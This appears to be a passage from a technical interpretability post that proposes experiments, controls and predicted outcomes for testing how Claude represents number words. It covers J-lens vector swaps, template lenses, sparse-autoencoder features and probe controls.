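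Sparse-autoencoder features are a third option. Gurnee and colleagues sort them by projecting each feature's direction through the J-lens and measuring the excess kurtosis of the token scores, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest. A feature for numeric limits and ranges had a kurtosis of 20.9, higher than about 99.9% of all features, and its top tokens were words such as "limits". A feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation had a kurtosis of 0.5, and one for the loop variable in a countdown had 0.3. The top tokens for both were unrelated to their apparent meaning. So Claude has at least some features for numerical details that can't be identified from their top J-lens tokens. However, the page-range feature marks a digit's role and may not represent its value.

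The test is to find features that are active for "seven" in several contexts, switch them off, and switch on the corresponding features for "three". If swapping low-kurtosis features changes the answer while the lens coordinates stay fixed, that would be good evidence against a measurement artefact.

Such a result would still fit both format mismatch and separate processing. To distinguish them, one can derive directions from one relation and use them on another. Testing every pairing of four relations, such as "after", "before", "twice" and "half of", gives a four-by-four table. Under format mismatch, directions from "after" should work nearly as well on "twice" as on "after". If directions work only on the relation they came from, along the table's diagonal, the circuits probably don't share a representation. Some loss off the diagonal is normal, because each set of directions contains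 errors from its own prompts. Fitting two sets on separate halves of the "after" prompts shows how much loss to expect from these errors alone.

Published work covers parts of this test. Kantamneni and Tegmark swapped helices that they had fitted separately for each task, and Levy and Geva flipped digits, but neither pair compared their edits with a failed J-lens swap.

### The template lens

The template lens, which covers words without a token of their own, lies somewhere between the J-lens and a probe. To build it, Gurnee and colleagues chose about 12,700 common words and asked Claude to write short passages that lead up to each one and stop just before it. The topic and style varied, and the word itself never appeared. They then averaged the model's hidden states at the last position of the passages for a word w, which gives μ_w, and computed:

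t_w(ℓ) = (Σ_ℓ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w(ℓ) − μ(ℓ))

Here μ is the average over the passages for all words, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each coordinate of the hidden state varies and how much the coordinates vary together. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable.

Multiplying by the inverse reduces the influence of coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. In an invented example with two independent coordinates, the passages for a word differ from the average by (2, 1), and the coordinates have variances of 100 and 1. The template is then about (0.02, 1). The first coordinate shifts more, but it gets little weight because the shift is small compared with its usual variation.

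The team connects this to the J-lens through Stein's lemma, a result about normally distributed variables:

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹E[g(x)(x − μ)]

If x is the hidden state and g(x) is the probability that the next word is w, the left side is the average effect of a small change in the hidden state on that probability, which is close to what the J-lens measures. The right side is proportional to the template. The lemma is a reason to expect the J-lens and the template to behave similarly, but it doesn't prove that they do, because real hidden states are not normally distributed and the next word depends on more than one of them.

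Swapping templates sometimes changed Claude's answer when swapping J-lens vectors did not. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude answered "Russian". Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not. For single-token concepts, the two lenses worked about equally well. On one set of questions, the template lens was slightly better for swaps and slightly worse for readings, and on another set the reverse was true.

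It also has weaknesses. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer too early instead of the intermediate step. At the last layer, the word the model was about to write appeared among the top ten templates only 67% of the time. A few words came up in many texts where they were irrelevant, and the team had to filter them out. Each template takes a few hundred runs of the model.

Templates would make it possible to test numbers such as twenty-two or 12,345 in models that have no single token for them. In a model that writes "twenty-two" in pieces, a passage that leads up to it also leads up to "twenty", so the template might capture only the twenties. Comparing the template with the average for twenty-one to twenty-nine, instead of the average for all words, would isolate the last digit.

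However, an ordinary template captures how a model represents a number it is about to say. A model that has just read "seven" and will say "eight" may represent seven differently. We can build a second "holding" template by applying the same formula to hidden states in which the model holds seven for a later step, using prompts with many different answers. If the ordinary template fails in a swap and the holding template works, the model uses different formats for saying a number and holding it. If both work where the J-lens vector failed, the J-lens vector was probably inaccurate, and its failure would be a measurement artefact.

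One could also add the twelve holding templates to the J-lens vectors and check whether sums of 25 vectors come closer to the hidden states in number prompts. Gurnee and colleagues propose a distance of this kind for comparing versions of J-space, but report no such comparison for numbers. A clear improvement on number prompts, but not on other text, would suggest that these hidden states contain quantities that no small set of tokens expresses. Adding any twelve vectors will help a little, so the experiment needs a control that adds twelve templates for unrelated words instead.

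### Changing the task, position, tokenizer and lens

Each test so far keeps the prompt fixed and changes the edit. Changing the prompts can show what triggers the weak projection. A two-by-two design would separate the effect of the category (numbers or months) from that of the task (recalling a fact or applying a relation of order). For example, "A group of three musicians is called a" requires a stored fact about a number, and "The month after March is" requires a relation of order between months. If number swaps fail on both tasks and month swaps succeed on both, numbers are the problem. If both kinds of swap fail only on relations, the task is the problem.

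Separate processing also predicts a difference between familiar and unusual questions. A model may have a dedicated circuit for "the number after seven" but is less likely to have one for "the first letter of the number after seven". Claude's character counts appeared in the lens only when a question called for them. If number words behave the same way, lens swaps should work only on the unusual question.

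The role of a lens vector can also depend on the task and the layer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Deleting the "France" vector between 38% and 54% of the model's depth barely affected Claude's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Deleting the vector between 75% and 92% made "France" less likely in both tasks. An experiment on numbers that used only one task or one band of layers could therefore miss a representation that affects the output in other tasks or at other layers.

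A test of position should measure the loading and swap the number separately at the number's own token, at the tokens after it and at the last token. The strongest version compares "21 * 2 + 7 =", where the model reads 21, with "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", where it computes 21. If a swap works only in the second prompt, even in the layers where copying the whole hidden state shows that the model still uses 21, then the result depends on whether the number was given or computed, which would rule out a general fault in the "21" vector.

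One can't change the tokenizer of a trained model, and two models with different tokenizers usually differ in many other ways, so it is easier to compare numbers within one model. In a model with single-digit tokens, "7" has a lens vector and "22" does not, but both have templates. If J-lens swaps fail for both numbers and template swaps work for both, the missing token is not the main cause of the failures. A cleaner experiment would train small models on the same text with different tokenizers, though small models may give poor J-lenses.

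The last test is to vary the lens recipe. If number swaps then succeed, the original failure was a measurement artefact. The code behind the pre-fitted lenses in *jacobian-lens* lets the user choose the target layer, and Gurnee and colleagues describe variants that include only a position's effect on itself or only its effect on later positions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the derivatives are concentrated in a small share of position pairs, and proposes keeping only the pairs with the largest derivatives and treating the rest as noise. This might sharpen number vectors or discard the few positions at which numbers matter.

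There is a more direct way to check whether averaging hides a number. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that a direction's contribution to the lens is limited by how consistent its effect is across contexts and across distances in the text. For a candidate number direction w, such as one from the helix, a simple measure of consistency across contexts is:

coherence(w) = |average of J_p w| / average of |J_p w|

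J_p is the Jacobian for a single prompt p. The coherence is 1 if the direction w always has the same effect and 0 if its effects cancel completely. If a direction has strong effects in single prompts but low coherence, the model uses it but the averaged lens cannot detect it. If the effects are weak in every prompt, the model probably doesn't use that direction at those layers. Nobody seems to have reported this measurement for numbers.

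### Controls

A large enough change to a hidden state will alter the answer whatever its direction, so the usual control is a random vector of the same length, applied at the same layer and position. This control is rather weak because, in 2,560 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction the model uses, and so mostly has no specific effect.

Gurnee and colleagues used stricter controls in some experiments. In the test of naming and avoiding, an equally large change along the vector of another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect than deleting the implied concept. In other experiments, they took control directions from the model's hidden states on unrelated text, sometimes after removing the directions' J-space components. For "seven", suitable controls would be equally large swaps of "two" for "nine" and of one month for another.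 Scoring the exact expected answer also helps rule out general damage as the explanation, because a damaged model is unlikely to produce "four" by accident.

Probes need their own control, because a probe that reads twelve number words from their own positions with 100% accuracy may only have learned to recognise twelve words. To check this, one can assign the labels at random, so that every "seven" is labelled 4 and every "two" is labelled 11, and train the probe again. If it still reaches 100% on new sentences, the original accuracy was no evidence of a code for quantity. A better test leaves some numbers out of the training data and checks whether the probe can read them. The studies of the helix and of number embeddings used both checks on numerals.

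One should also measure a control's score instead of assuming it. A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* tested a J-lens for Qwen 2.5 7B as a detector of hidden behaviour. The lens scored 0.746, not far above the 0.690 of a simple word-frequency baseline. With labels transplanted onto inputs that lacked the behaviour, it scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659). The commenter describes this as chance, but if chance is 0.5, the interval excludes it.

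A failed swap means little unless the experiment could have detected a successful one. One can check this by adding a known amount of the " seven" vector to the hidden states of a prompt without numbers, then testing whether the lens shows " seven" and whether a swap to " three" changes the number the model outputs. Repeating the test with smaller amounts gives the smallest loading that the method can detect. For example, if the method misses loadings below 0.08 and number words have a loading of 0.05 (both figures are invented), the failed swaps were uninformative.

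Gurnee and colleagues showed that planting can work. They told Claude that a thought might have been implanted and added the J-lens vector for one of 100 concepts throughout the user's message. Claude named the right concept in most trials. Edits of the same size along the parts of concept vectors outside J-space produced few reports, and so did edits several times stronger. An experiment on numbers should therefore also plant seven along the helix, and should judge success by a calculation as well as by a report, because the model may be able to compute with a number it can't name.

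### Results that would stay ambiguous

A successful swap along a probe's direction is the easiest result to misread. Later layers may convert the new number into token form and use only that, as they seem to have done with most of the remainder's 28% in two-step reasoning. Unless the lens coordinates are held fixed, this looks the same as a format mismatch. Fixing them can also mislead, in either direction. The number can return to J-space through a token missing from the list of held tokens, such as "7" or a word in another language, and if the list includes the answer, the edit fails because the answer itself is held fixed.

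A swap that only partly works is also hard to interpret. A model might hold seven in two codes and combine them, so that changing one leaves the other supporting the original answer. Changing both together would reveal this if it succeeded far more often than the success rates of the two separate swaps added together. Some results may also fall between format mismatch and separate processing. If one direction works for "after", "before" and "twice" but not for "half of", the representation is partly shared, and there is no agreed number of relations at which it counts as a common format.

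If every narrow swap fails but copying the whole hidden state works, the number is present in a form that none of the methods captured. This result would make a simple measurement artefact less likely, provided the test with the planted number succeeded. It would not distinguish a complicated shared code from several private ones.

The predictions below assume that the country swaps work on the same model and that the edits fall in layers where the model still uses the number.

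| Test | Measurement artefact | Format mismatch | Separate processing | Closest published result on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool and rank number tokens, then swap whole groups | Numbers catch up with months, and group swaps work | Ranking may improve, but group swaps mostly fail | Group swaps fail on familiar relations | Rankings among number tokens in open models; group swaps of Claude's character counts |
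| Swap the J-space part and the remainder at equal size | The J-space part changes the answer | The remainder changes the answer across relations | The remainder works only for some relations | Patching of 21 and 42 in Claude, without a split |
| Swap the remainder with lens coordinates fixed | The effect nearly disappears | The effect remains across relations | The effect remains for the matching relation | Results for other concepts only |
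| Swap along helix, probe or autoencoder directions | Works mainly by way of token directions | Works, and transfers between relations | Works for the relation used to find the directions | Helix patching and digit flips on numerals |
| Swap number templates | Both kinds of template work | The holding template works better than the saying template | Holding templates don't transfer between relations | Template results for words and names |
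| Compare familiar and unusual questions | Lens swaps fail on both until the score or vector improves | Lens swaps fail wherever the model uses the quantity code | Lens swaps work on unusual questions and fail on familiar ones | Line breaking and character counts in Claude |
| Change the lens recipe | Some recipes make number swaps work | Little improvement | Little improvement | Variants tested on intermediate concepts, with no separate result for number words |
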